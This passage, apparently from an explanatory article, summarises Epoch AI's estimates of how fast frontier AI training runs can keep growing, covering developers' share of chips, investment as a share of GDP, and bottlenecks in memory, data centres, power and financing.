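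Leading developers can first acquire a larger share of the world's chips and devote a larger share of their own chips to the final training run. OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the chips in operation at the end of 2025, and the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half between them. Final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that shifting chips towards training could keep runs growing 5-fold a year for another one to two years, even if developers' total compute grew more slowly.

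Neither reserve can exceed 100 per cent. In Epoch AI's example, two developers start with 20 per cent of the world's chips and quadruple their computing power each year, while the world's total computing power triples. They would hold 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. The price of a GPU-hour has risen by around 30 per cent this year, which suggests that the competition for chips has already begun.

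Once the reserves are gone, the largest runs can grow only as fast as total chip output, unless companies spend far more. Investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world GDP. With performance per dollar growing 49 per cent a year, increasing chip output 5-fold each year would require spending to grow about 3.4-fold a year. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would then reach $11 trillion in 2029, about a tenth of world GDP. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI were dramatically speeding up the economy. But even if spending stopped growing, factories would keep adding to the world's stock of chips, and developers would keep training new models.

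Of the physical inputs, memory is the most likely to hold back growth first, because makers have sold out and cannot expand much before 2028. Data centres are faster to build. A gigawatt site takes about two years and a very large power plant two to three, although new AI chips need more than 10 gigawatts in total. Financing may tighten soon afterwards, because investment already takes up most of the big cloud companies' operating profits. Investors also prefer to fund growth in steps and see returns before going further, and each step takes longer as projects get larger. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in computing power adds a year to the lead time, though it could add as little as four months. An extra year per tenfold increase would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035.
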